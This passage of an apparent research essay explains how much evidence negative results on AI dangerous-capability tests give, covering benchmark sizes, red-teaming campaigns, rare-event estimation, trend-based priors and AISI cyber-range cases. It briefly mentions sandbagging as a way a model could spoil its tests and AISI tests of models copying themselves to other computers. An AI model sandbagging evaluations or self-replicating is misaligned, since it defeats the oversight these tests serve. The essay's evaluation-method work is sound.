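Kaur studies benchmarks on which a model produces no harmful outputs, and uses a different comparison. The alternative to a harm rate of p is half that rate, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2)

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, which gives the weak ratio of 0.77 at p = 0.001.

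A benchmark with no successes needs about 2 × ln F / p prompts to divide the odds by a factor F, where p is the success rate. For a factor of ten, that is 458 prompts if the rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. If testers can run at most N independent trials, two theorems by Kaur put the boundary at a rate of about 2 × ln F / N. A benchmark within that limit and with no successes can divide the odds by F if the rate is above the boundary, but not if it is below, however varied the prompts. With N = 100,000 and F = 2, the boundary is a rate of about 1 in 72,000.

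Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons-related category falls below the boundary, since nobody has measured the rates well. A stricter judge would count more outputs as harmful and so raise p. The limit of 100,000 trials is also an assumption about cost. Angell and colleagues drew more than three million samples from each of their models, although a tester learns less from repeated answers to 313 requests than from answers to three million different ones.

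In this table, the middle columns follow Kaur's comparison and the last column uses "never" as the alternative, all for 520 prompts.

| Rate p | Harmful outputs expected at p | None seen, p against p/2 | One seen, p against p/2 | None seen, p against never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.95 | 0.95 |

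Kaur also calculates a crossing rate, at which a clean result and a single harmful output are equally strong evidence. It is about 0.13% for 520 prompts. The harmful output is stronger evidence than the clean result below that rate, and weaker evidence above it. Kaur uses this to answer critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

The answer is fair, but the comparison is less striking than it sounds. At a rate of 1%, both ratios are below 1, so even a single harmful output is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would have produced about five. Kaur notes that a single harmful output begins to favor the lower rate at twice the crossing rate. The two results therefore point in opposite directions, with the clean result being the stronger evidence, only between 0.13% and 0.27%.

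The likelihood ratio also depends on the alternative. At a rate of 0.1%, a clean result has a ratio of 0.77 against half the rate but 0.59 against "never". A model with half the rate would also often produce a clean result, so distinguishing 0.1% from half that rate takes about twice as many trials as distinguishing it from "never". Kaur's comparison with half the rate suits a developer who claims to have halved a harm rate, while "never" suits a tester who asks whether a model can do something at all. Switching to "never" only halves the boundary rate, so Kaur's practical warning about very rare harms still applies.

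Kaur's claim that a clean result has a ratio of about 1 against "never", "whatever n is", is wrong for any fixed rate above zero. By Kaur's figures, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of a clean result in 520 trials, 12% in 2,100 and 0.7% in 5,000. The ratio stays near 1 only while the number of trials multiplied by the harm rate is well below 1. However, for any number of trials, some rate above zero is low enough that a clean result is still likely, so no number of clean trials can refute a hypothesis that allows every rate above zero.

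Comparing two models takes even more data. Kaur estimates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. This is a problem for developers who infer that a new model is safe because it does no worse than an older one.

### What counts as a trial

The same formula covers expert red-teaming, in which people search for a way to make the model misbehave. Kaur replaces p and p/2 with the probabilities that the procedure succeeds against a dangerous model and against an acceptable one, which correspond to s and a. In an invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.11. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to match that if the harm rate p were 0.1%.

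If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would have a likelihood ratio of 0.67, and five failures together would be weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. The attack success rate that red-teamers usually report can't distinguish these two campaigns. This matters more for tests of refusal, where a good enough jailbreak may work on nearly every model, than for long simulated attacks that incapable models almost never complete.

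A hundred adaptive probes by one expert count as only one trial, because one wrong idea about how the model works can make them all fail. Suppose such a campaign would detect 60% of capable models, a figure that positive controls could supply. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.4. A tester who treated the probes as a hundred independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would calculate 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006 and overstate the evidence almost 70-fold. Benchmark prompts can also depend on one another. By Kaur's approximation, 520 prompts written in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones.

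Developers do not always make the unit of measurement clear. Kaur examines Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, readers can calculate the rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per response, which matters more for users.

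### Learning from near misses

A count of zero doesn't distinguish a model that almost succeeded from one that never came close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model gives a specific harmful output, even if it didn't give that output when tested. They then use how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries to forecast what will happen over many more queries than they tested.

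If Q is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries, −ln Q tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the output, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third, the worst of 100,000 queries will elicit the output 1.7% of the time, and the worst of a million 6.5% of the time. A tester who had tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no successes.

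Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of these experiments measured the model's probability of producing one specific harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. Each forecast is based on only the ten highest probabilities in the sample. The method also depends on later queries resembling the test queries, but an attacker will change approach after each refusal.

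Even a small change of wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with a rephrasing. Even a very long run of failures on the original wording would have been little evidence about the rephrased request.

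They could estimate such low rates because they sampled from an unsafe version of the model, created by altering its internal activations, instead of waiting for the original to produce a harmful answer. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original was to give it compared with the unsafe version. If the original is a thousandth as likely as the unsafe version to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on single questions to small models that answer without a separate reasoning stage.

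A rare success may also come at the end of several steps that are each more common. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an estimator that writes a small probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift their sampling towards the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

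Testers could similarly split a long cyberattack into stages and measure a model's success rate at each one. If an attack has five stages and the model gets through each one 10% of the time, it completes the whole attack about once in 100,000 attempts. Testers would need about 300,000 full attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one success. With 100 attempts at each stage, or 500 in all, they would expect about ten successes per stage and could multiply the five rates to estimate the rate for the whole attack. Attempts at later stages would have to start from positions the model had reached by itself, because positions prepared by the testers might be easier or harder to continue from.

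## Where does the prior probability come from?

Two testers who agree on the likelihood ratio of a failure can still reach very different posterior probabilities if they start from different priors. A doctor can start from the share of similar patients who turned out to have the disease. Testers have no such population for a new AI model, but its predecessors' abilities have grown at a fairly regular pace, so they can forecast what the new model should be able to do before they test it.

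### Turning a trend into a prior

Suppose the last model that testers measured had a time horizon of 2 hours. The new model is six months newer, and the dangerous task would take a human expert 8 hours, which is two doublings above the old horizon. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the horizon should double 6 / 4.7 = 1.28 times in six months. The new model's forecast horizon is then 4.8 hours, about 0.72 of a doubling short of the task.

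The forecast could be wrong in either direction. Suppose its error, counted in doublings, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, so that about two times in three the true horizon lies between half and twice the forecast. The prior is the chance that the model beats the forecast by at least 0.72 of a doubling, which is 23%. In general:

prior = 1 − Φ([log₂(T / H) − m / d] / σ)

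Here T is the length of the task, H the last measured horizon, m the number of months since that measurement, d the doubling time in months, and σ the forecast error in doublings. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x.

With a doubling time of 8 months, the forecast is only 3.4 hours and the prior is 11%. The table shows how both priors change after one failure on a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and no false positives.

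| Forecast error (doublings) | Prior, 4.7 months | After a failure | Prior, 8 months | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 23% | 5.8% | 11% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% | 27% | 6.8% |

A wider error raises the prior here because the forecast is below the task's length of 8 hours. If the forecast were above 8 hours, a wider error would lower the prior.

An error of one doubling is plausible, though testers should work it out for their own case. Part of the error comes from measurement. METR (2026) says the uncertainty from its choice of tasks is often a factor of two in both directions. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about half a doubling. The shape of the fitted curve also matters, since reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' horizons at 50% success by up to 35% and raise those at 80% success by up to 100%.

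Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even a perfectly measured horizon leaves a lot of doubt about whether a model can do a particular task.

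The total error is √(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.49), or about one doubling, if measurement contributes 0.5 of a doubling, the new model's departure from the trend another 0.5, and the peculiarities of the task 0.7. This assumes the three errors are independent.

### Which trend?

Both doubling times in the example are AISI estimates. The November 2025 estimate was roughly eight months for cyber tasks, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described as an upper bound. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model keeps this estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which corresponds to priors between 30% and 21%.

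Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It also couldn't measure the two models' horizons well, because they completed nearly all of its longest tasks, none of which takes an expert more than 12 hours.

METR has the longest record for software. In March 2025, it compared several curves for models released since 2019 and found that an exponential, with a doubling time of about seven months, fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This early work gave forecasters a simple way to predict what agents could do from release dates alone. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the estimates in January with more tasks. The doubling time depended heavily on the starting year:

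| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast horizon | Prior | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 3.4 hours | 11% | 2.3% |
| METR software, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.8 hours | 14% | 3.2% |
| AISI cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 4.8 hours | 23% | 5.8% |
| METR software, since 2023 | 131 days | 5.3 hours | 27% | 7.0% |
| METR software, since 2024 | 89 days | 8.3 hours | 52% | 18% |

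(All rows use the same 2-hour starting point, 8-hour task and error of one doubling.)

The prior also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89, which would give a prior of 37% instead of 52%. People had completed and timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the lengths of the others were estimates.

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

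The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a broader check because it combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A separate Epoch AI analysis going back to 2021 found that the pace increased around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Anyone who extrapolated the older trend through 2025 would have set their priors too low.

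Progress may have sped up again. According to a summary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

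Epoch AI's scores follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the highest score from any developer rose by only about 15 points a year between GPT-5, in August 2025, and Fable 5, so part of Anthropic's gain was catching up with other developers. A tester with a new Anthropic model would get a higher prior from the company's own trend than from the industry's.

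If the 4.7-month doubling time halved, the prior in the example would rise from 23% to 71%. 71% is probably too high for a central estimate, because AISI's fit already includes some months of the faster period. But the eight-month trend, which AISI has replaced, now deserves little weight.

### Errors in the starting point

Over a few months, an error in the starting time horizon can matter more than an error in the doubling time, although most arguments about trends are about the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

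In the example, changing the 4.7-month doubling time by 10% keeps the prior between 20% and 28%. Changing the 2-hour starting horizon by a factor of 2.3 lets it range from 3% to 68%.

Part of this error may cancel out. The formula uses only the ratio of the task's length to the horizon, so if the people who timed the benchmark and the people who timed the dangerous task were equally slow, both numbers are too high by the same factor. The errors don't cancel this way if testers take the horizon from METR's contractors and the dangerous task's length from one specialist's guess. METR's contractors usually know less about a task's background than someone who does the same work every day, so METR's benchmark times are probably on the long side.

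### Trends built from under-elicited scores

Errors in the tests behind a trend carry over to a prior based on that trend. AISI measured its horizons in runs capped at 2.5 million tokens, and the best models' horizon was about seven times longer with a cap of 50 million. If the 2-hour horizon in the example came from runs with the 2.5-million cap, but the capability hypothesis allows 50 million tokens, the starting horizon should be 14 hours, assuming the same factor applies. The prior would then be 98% instead of 23%.

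The spending cap may also distort the slope of the trend. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR notes that a score at a fixed level of spending is less useful if results keep improving as spending rises. It also sees some reason to believe that new models gain most at high spending. If so, a trend measured at low spending would understate how fast capabilities are growing.

Such an error can add to an error in the sensitivity, since both can make the model look safer. If the dangerous-capability test has the same low cap as the trend, a tester can start with too low a prior and then treat the failure as stronger evidence than it is.

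### From the benchmark to the dangerous task

The opposite error is to assume that success on a benchmark carries over to a task that looks quite different. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares horizons predicted from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their internal work. At 80% success, the predicted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

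A factor of 33 is about five doublings, far outside an error of one doubling. If the dangerous task were as messy as the work inside those companies, the 4.8-hour forecast would shrink to about 9 minutes, and an 8-hour task would almost certainly be out of reach. A tester who sees a 30% chance that the task is that messy, and otherwise trusts the trend, should lower the prior from 23% to 16%.

How much weight a software trend deserves depends on the danger. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and in its earlier work agents did worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Hacking into a test network is similar to METR's tasks, since the model can see whether an exploit has worked. Planning a covert operation over several months is much less similar, and METR expects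 horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. For such a task, a software trend is evidence of little more than general improvement in models.

### Jumps

A normal distribution makes large surprises very rare, which is hard to square with two models in a row beating AISI's trends. Testers can allow for jumps by mixing two forecasts. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the new model is a jump, two doublings above the usual forecast:

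0.9 × 23.5% + 0.1 × 89.9% = 30%

With the eight-month trend, the same allowance raises the prior from 11% to 17%. So a small chance of a jump matters most when the ordinary forecast is well below the level the task requires, which is when testers are most tempted to skip the test.

Capability can also jump without a new product. The stronger version of Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower was a later checkpoint of the same model, so a prior based on a model's name or public release date can be outdated by the time the developer finishes training.

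### Similar models and tasks that no model had done

If other models of similar strength have taken the same test, testers can base the prior on those results instead of a trend. Suppose two of five such models passed. With a sensitivity of 0.8, two passes suggest that about 2.5 of the five were capable, so the prior is about 50%, higher than the 40% pass rate. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but it's a useful check on a trend that gives 5%.

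A predecessor can also set a lower bound on the prior. If the new model can do everything the old one could, its prior can't be lower than the old one's posterior, and usually it should be a good deal higher.

The weakest argument for a low prior is that no model has ever done the task. According to AISI, no model could complete its expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that the best models almost never completed hour-long software tasks in late 2023 but did so more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. On AISI's tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers, success rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

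Failures by weak models are poor evidence about a much stronger one. By March 2025, AISI had been testing models for 17 months without a success on the expert-level challenges. If the chance of a first success were the same every month and every value were equally plausible beforehand, the chance for the next month would be 1 in 19, or about 5%. But the chance wasn't the same every month, because the models of March 2025 were much stronger than those of November 2023.

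These cases have the same flaw as the famous re-tests, because people remember the tasks that models later managed. But AISI also reported that models still struggled to design plasmids, the circular pieces of DNA that genetic engineers use, from start to finish. A fairer method is to list every task that no model could do on a given date and count how many at least one model managed within six months. If the count is 10 out of 40, the chance that some model will manage a similar task within six months is about 25%. The chance for one particular model is lower, unless it is the strongest.

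### Asking forecasters

People who follow the field can weigh things that a curve leaves out, such as a new training method, but their recent forecasts have been poor, mostly because they expected too little progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored forecasts made over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd had been more optimistic about progress than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

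This is a record of benchmarks and revenue, not dangerous capabilities, and 18 months is short. It is still a good reason to distrust a panel that gives a very low prior without explaining why the usual pace of improvement won't apply. If a panel has made enough past forecasts to compare with outcomes, testers can correct its numbers. For example, if events the panel rated at 10% happened 20% of the time, testers should change its next 10% forecast to 20%.

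Evaluators should correct only once for forecasters' tendency to guess too low. A panel that has read about its past errors may already have raised its estimates, and a recent trend already includes the models that surprised forecasters. Raising the prior again would count those surprises twice.

### Counting a failure twice

The more dangerous mistake is to use a prior that already reflects the failure. Say a panel knows that a model failed the test and has already cut its odds by a factor of five, which leaves a 5.8% chance that the model has the capability. If the developer takes 5.8% as the prior and updates on the same failure with a sensitivity of 0.8, the posterior falls to 1.2%. The failure has then been counted twice, and the odds have fallen by a factor of 25 instead of five.

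The test result can easily influence the prior by accident. The experts may have seen a draft of the test report. A general score for the new model may include the test as a component. A developer may also choose a slower trend after seeing the failure, because the slower trend now looks more reasonable. The simplest protection is to write down the prior, and the data behind it, before anyone runs the test.

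The prior should include the new model's other results. If testers have measured the model's horizon directly, they don't need to extrapolate from its predecessor. AISI estimates horizons from short, separate tasks and excludes its cyber ranges, so a tester can base the prior on the horizon and then update on a failure at the Cooling Tower range without using any result twice. The failure is weaker evidence, though, if the same poor scaffold held the model back on both the short tasks and the range.

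### How a negative result ages

Time alone doesn't change the posterior for a fixed checkpoint, set of tools and budget, but people use the result to make decisions about models in the world, which do change.

The tools for using a model can improve after its release. AISI compared software agents built with the best outside scaffolds to the strongest models in a basic scaffold. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and the newest model in a basic scaffold had never matched the previous generation's best agent. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI couldn't tell whether that would last. A failure with last year's scaffold is therefore weaker evidence about what people can do with the same model today.

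The result goes out of date much faster if people apply it to the model's successors. In the original example, with an error of one doubling and a failure at a sensitivity of 0.8, the failure makes horizons above 8 hours less likely. But horizons of 5, 6 or 7 hours remain quite plausible, and from there a successor needs only a small improvement to reach 8 hours. The table gives the probability, before anyone tests the successor, that it can do the task. It assumes that the successor improves exactly on trend and that the test was equally sensitive to all capable models.

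| Successor's age relative to the tested model | 4.7-month trend | 8-month trend |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model itself | 5.8% | 2.3% |
| 3 months newer | 34% | 12% |
| 6 months newer | 64% | 24% |
| 12 months newer | 96% | 56% |

Without the failure, the probability that a successor six months newer has the capability would have been 71% on the faster trend. The failure divided the odds by five for the tested model but lowered the successor's probability by only seven percentage points. A developer that cites last spring's negative result for this autumn's model is therefore relying almost entirely on the trend, even if it hasn't examined the trend.

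Published research is often out of date before it appears. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the models in the median paper were 10.45 index points behind the best available at the time of testing, and that the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, 10.45 points is about nine months. The gap was only 3.52 points in papers that stated when the testing took place, so part of the larger figure may come from guessed dates. Even that smaller gap is about three months of progress, not counting the wait for publication.

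#### A model of slow detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe mathematically how tests fall behind. They place all dangers on a single scale, y, from mild to severe. Each test targets one level of danger, and a model always fails tests above its true level, so there are no false positives. The test-sensitivity rate, r(y), describes how densely effective tests cover each level. Evaluators estimate the danger as the highest level that any test detects.

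Suppose the threshold that matters is y\* and the model's true level, y, is above it. The tests miss the crossing only if every test between the two levels misses, which has the probability:

1 − s = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y\* to y

If r has the same value k at every level, then s = 1 − e^(−k(y − y\*)). The sensitivity is close to zero for a model that has just crossed the threshold and rises as the model moves further past it. With k = 0.5, the tests detect 39% of models that are one level past the threshold and 78% of those three levels past it. With k = 2, the figures are 86% and 99.8%.

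In one illustration, the danger rises by one level per time step and the threshold is halfway up a ten-level scale. Thorough testing detects the crossing after an average delay of 0.5 steps. Testing at a quarter of that rate takes 1.5 steps, and just under 10% of the time it never detects the crossing. (Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these numbers.) If one step were one doubling of the time horizon, at 4.7 months each, the delays would be about two months and seven months, and every test report during them would be a false negative.

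The results are worse when evaluators stop building harder tests. If the rate drops to 0.1 just above the threshold, at level 6, the chance of never detecting the crossing is about 10% with thorough testing below that level and 40% with the weaker testing. If the threshold is in the thinly tested region, the chance is above 80% in both cases, because good tests for milder dangers don't help. Bova and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to divide their budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

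Their model also assumes that a test that has missed a capability once will keep missing it, so rerunning old tests on each new model provides new evidence only about the levels the new model has just reached. This assumption is pessimistic for a test whose results depend heavily on chance, but reasonable for one with a broken server or a budget that is always too small.

The weak point is r(y). Bova and colleagues found that they could not easily recover the rates from evaluations published by Apollo Research and METR, which give success rates for families of tasks that don't line up along one scale of danger. They also warn that if past tests were too insensitive, forecasts based on them will be too low, and evaluators may spot a sudden acceleration late. An insensitive test can therefore miss a capability in this year's model and also lower the trend that supplies next year's prior.

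## What posteriors do real negative results support?

In 2026, evaluators published four negative results, three on hacking and one on laboratory biology, in enough detail for the whole calculation. All the priors are assumed and deliberately wide.

### GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy

Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates the internal network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI planted a weak route in its earlier ranges for models to find. The network in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has none, so a model has to find a route that the designers missed. The network has automated security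 controls but no human defenders.

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model from July, failed every attempt.

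Sol's failure bears on two capability hypotheses:

- **Astra-level claim:** Sol, working alone in AISI's set-up, completes Zero Energy about as reliably as the two Astra models do.
- **Better-elicitation claim:** Sol, with more time, more tokens and better prompts than AISI gave it, completes Zero Energy in at least one attempt in ten.

The assumed priors are 5–30% for the Astra-level claim and 20–60% for the better-elicitation claim. Other evidence about Sol was mixed. OpenAI had rated its cyber capability "High" rather than "Critical", the top level. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems and completed 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once.

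#### The Astra models as positive controls

The two newer models succeeded in 23 of 23 completed runs. If the chance of success in one run were 0.88, a perfect record would happen about 5% of the time, so the sensitivity of a single run is above about 0.88 with 95% confidence. The rule for averaging miss rates gives an estimated miss rate of 1/25, or 0.04.

This is somewhat circular, because the Astra models count as capable only because they passed the test. An easy partial fix is to set aside one success from each model as proof of capability, which leaves 21 successes in 21 runs and changes the bound only slightly, to 0.87. A harder problem is that a capable model that always fails Zero Energy for some reason unrelated to its skill would never have joined the control group. The 23 runs also come from only two models, both from one developer. Counted by model, there are two detections out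 of two, which gives an average miss rate of 1/4.

The 0.88 figure therefore describes how reliably one run detects a model *like Astra*. It fits the Astra-level claim, which supposes that Sol is such a model, but would not fit a model that could only just complete the range.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Sol failed every attempt without giving their number. For the Astra-level claim, the number hardly matters. Even with only two attempts, the average chance that an Astra-level model fails both is 1/25 × 2/26, or 0.3%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from causes that would have spoiled all of Sol's runs together, such as a fault in how AISI connected the model, or sandbagging. With an assumed 2–10% chance of such a cause, the likelihood ratio is between:

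0.02 + 0.98 × 0.003 = 0.02 and 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.003 = 0.10

The posterior for the Astra-level claim is then between 0.1% and 4%. The controls make this about as strong as a negative result on a dangerous capability gets.

#### Sol with better elicitation

According to Thesis9, AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The Astra results make that plausible, because GPT-6 Astra's median run took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's and cost 2.6 times as much. If we assume that Sol would need more time and money than GPT-6 Astra by the same factors, its typical successful run would take about 118 hours and cost $1,100. A criminal group could easily pay that, but a test might well stop before Sol succeeded.

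The controls help little here because they passed without any extra elicitation. We have to estimate the sensitivity by guessing how often Sol would have succeeded in AISI's set-up if the claim were true. If we assume a success rate between 2% and 10% per run, and that Sol had 12 runs, as each Astra model did, the chance of at least one success is between 0.22 and 0.72, and the likelihood ratio of the failure is between 0.78 and 0.28. The posterior is then between 7% and 54%, or between 13% and 58% if Sol had only five runs.

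So the same set of failures nearly rules out one claim about Sol and leaves the other close to where it started.

#### The set-up error

A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that AISI believes they effectively started as an attacker with a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

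The error matters much more for the successes than for the failure. The 23 successful runs don't show that the Astra models can break into Zero Energy from outside, whereas Sol failed at an easier task than AISI had planned. A model that could break in from outside and then take over the network could presumably also take it over from a foothold. The claim that Sol can do both at Astra's level therefore cannot be more probable than the claim about the foothold, so its posterior is also at most about 4%.

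Zero Energy is a warning about priors too. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", in a post that Constantin quotes. Suppose AISI had given GPT-6 Astra a 10% chance of completing the range, and a hidden fault had then made it fail. With a supposed sensitivity of 0.8, AISI would have lowered the probability to 2%, for a model that can complete the range every time. (Both numbers are assumed.)

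### Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower

The April 2026 checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of Cooling Tower and never completed the range. This failure is relevant to two claims. The *solo claim* is that the checkpoint can complete the whole range alone in at least one in ten attempts within AISI's token budget. The *industrial claim* is that it can complete the industrial part in at least one in ten attempts if it starts there.

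The assumed priors are 20–40% for the solo claim and 40–80% for the industrial claim. AISI reports that the same Mythos Preview checkpoint had completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, a corporate network range, against 16 for the next best model. The model was clearly not weak at attacking office systems in general, so something particular to Cooling Tower stopped it.

#### The solo claim

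The newer checkpoint that completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts can also serve as a control, though a much less reliable one than Astra. I assume that AISI made ten attempts at Cooling Tower in April, as it did on The Last Ones. Because the newer checkpoint failed seven of its ten attempts, the averaging rule gives a model like it an 8/12 chance of failing the first attempt. If it does, the chance of failing the second is 9/13, and so on up to 17/21 for the tenth. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.055 chance that such a model would fail all ten attempts.

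A model that only just meets the claim, with a success rate of one in ten, fails all ten attempts 35% of the time. The sensitivity therefore ranges from 0.65 to 0.94, depending on the model's capability, and the likelihood ratio from 0.35 to 0.055. The posterior for the solo claim falls to between 1.4% and 19%.

#### The industrial claim

A model with industrial skills but no way past the office systems would have failed the same way Mythos Preview did. So how strongly the failure suggests that Mythos Preview lacks industrial skills depends on what share of models with those skills could complete the whole range.

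Suppose 40 of 100 checkpoints have the industrial skill, and half of those 40 can also do everything alone. If those 20 only just meet the solo claim, about seven of them fail all ten attempts. The other 20 with the industrial skill and the 60 without it are certain to fail all ten. In total, 87 checkpoints fail every attempt, and 27 of them have the industrial skill, so ten failures lower the probability that a checkpoint has the skill from 40% to 31%.

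The likelihood ratio in this example is 27/40, or 0.67. If the 20 were as good as the newer checkpoint, the ratio would be 0.53. The posterior for the industrial claim ranges from 26% to 73% across the assumed priors.

More attempts from the same starting point would not have lowered the ratio much. It could not fall below 0.5 however many times AISI repeated the run, because half of the models with the skill would never reach the place where they could use it. Ten failed attempts that started in the industrial part would have had a ratio of at most 0.35, even for a model that only just meets the claim. Anyone worried about power stations would therefore learn more from moving the starting point than from any number of repeats.

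#### What the May success changes

The newer checkpoint was stronger in general, so its success does not show that the April version had the ability, but AISI's counts do not rule that out. If the two checkpoints were equally able and each had ten attempts, three total successes would all come from the later checkpoint about 11% of the time. On The Last Ones, where the score rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, equally able checkpoints would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 18% of the time. Both scores rose, so some real improvement is likely, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to tell how much.

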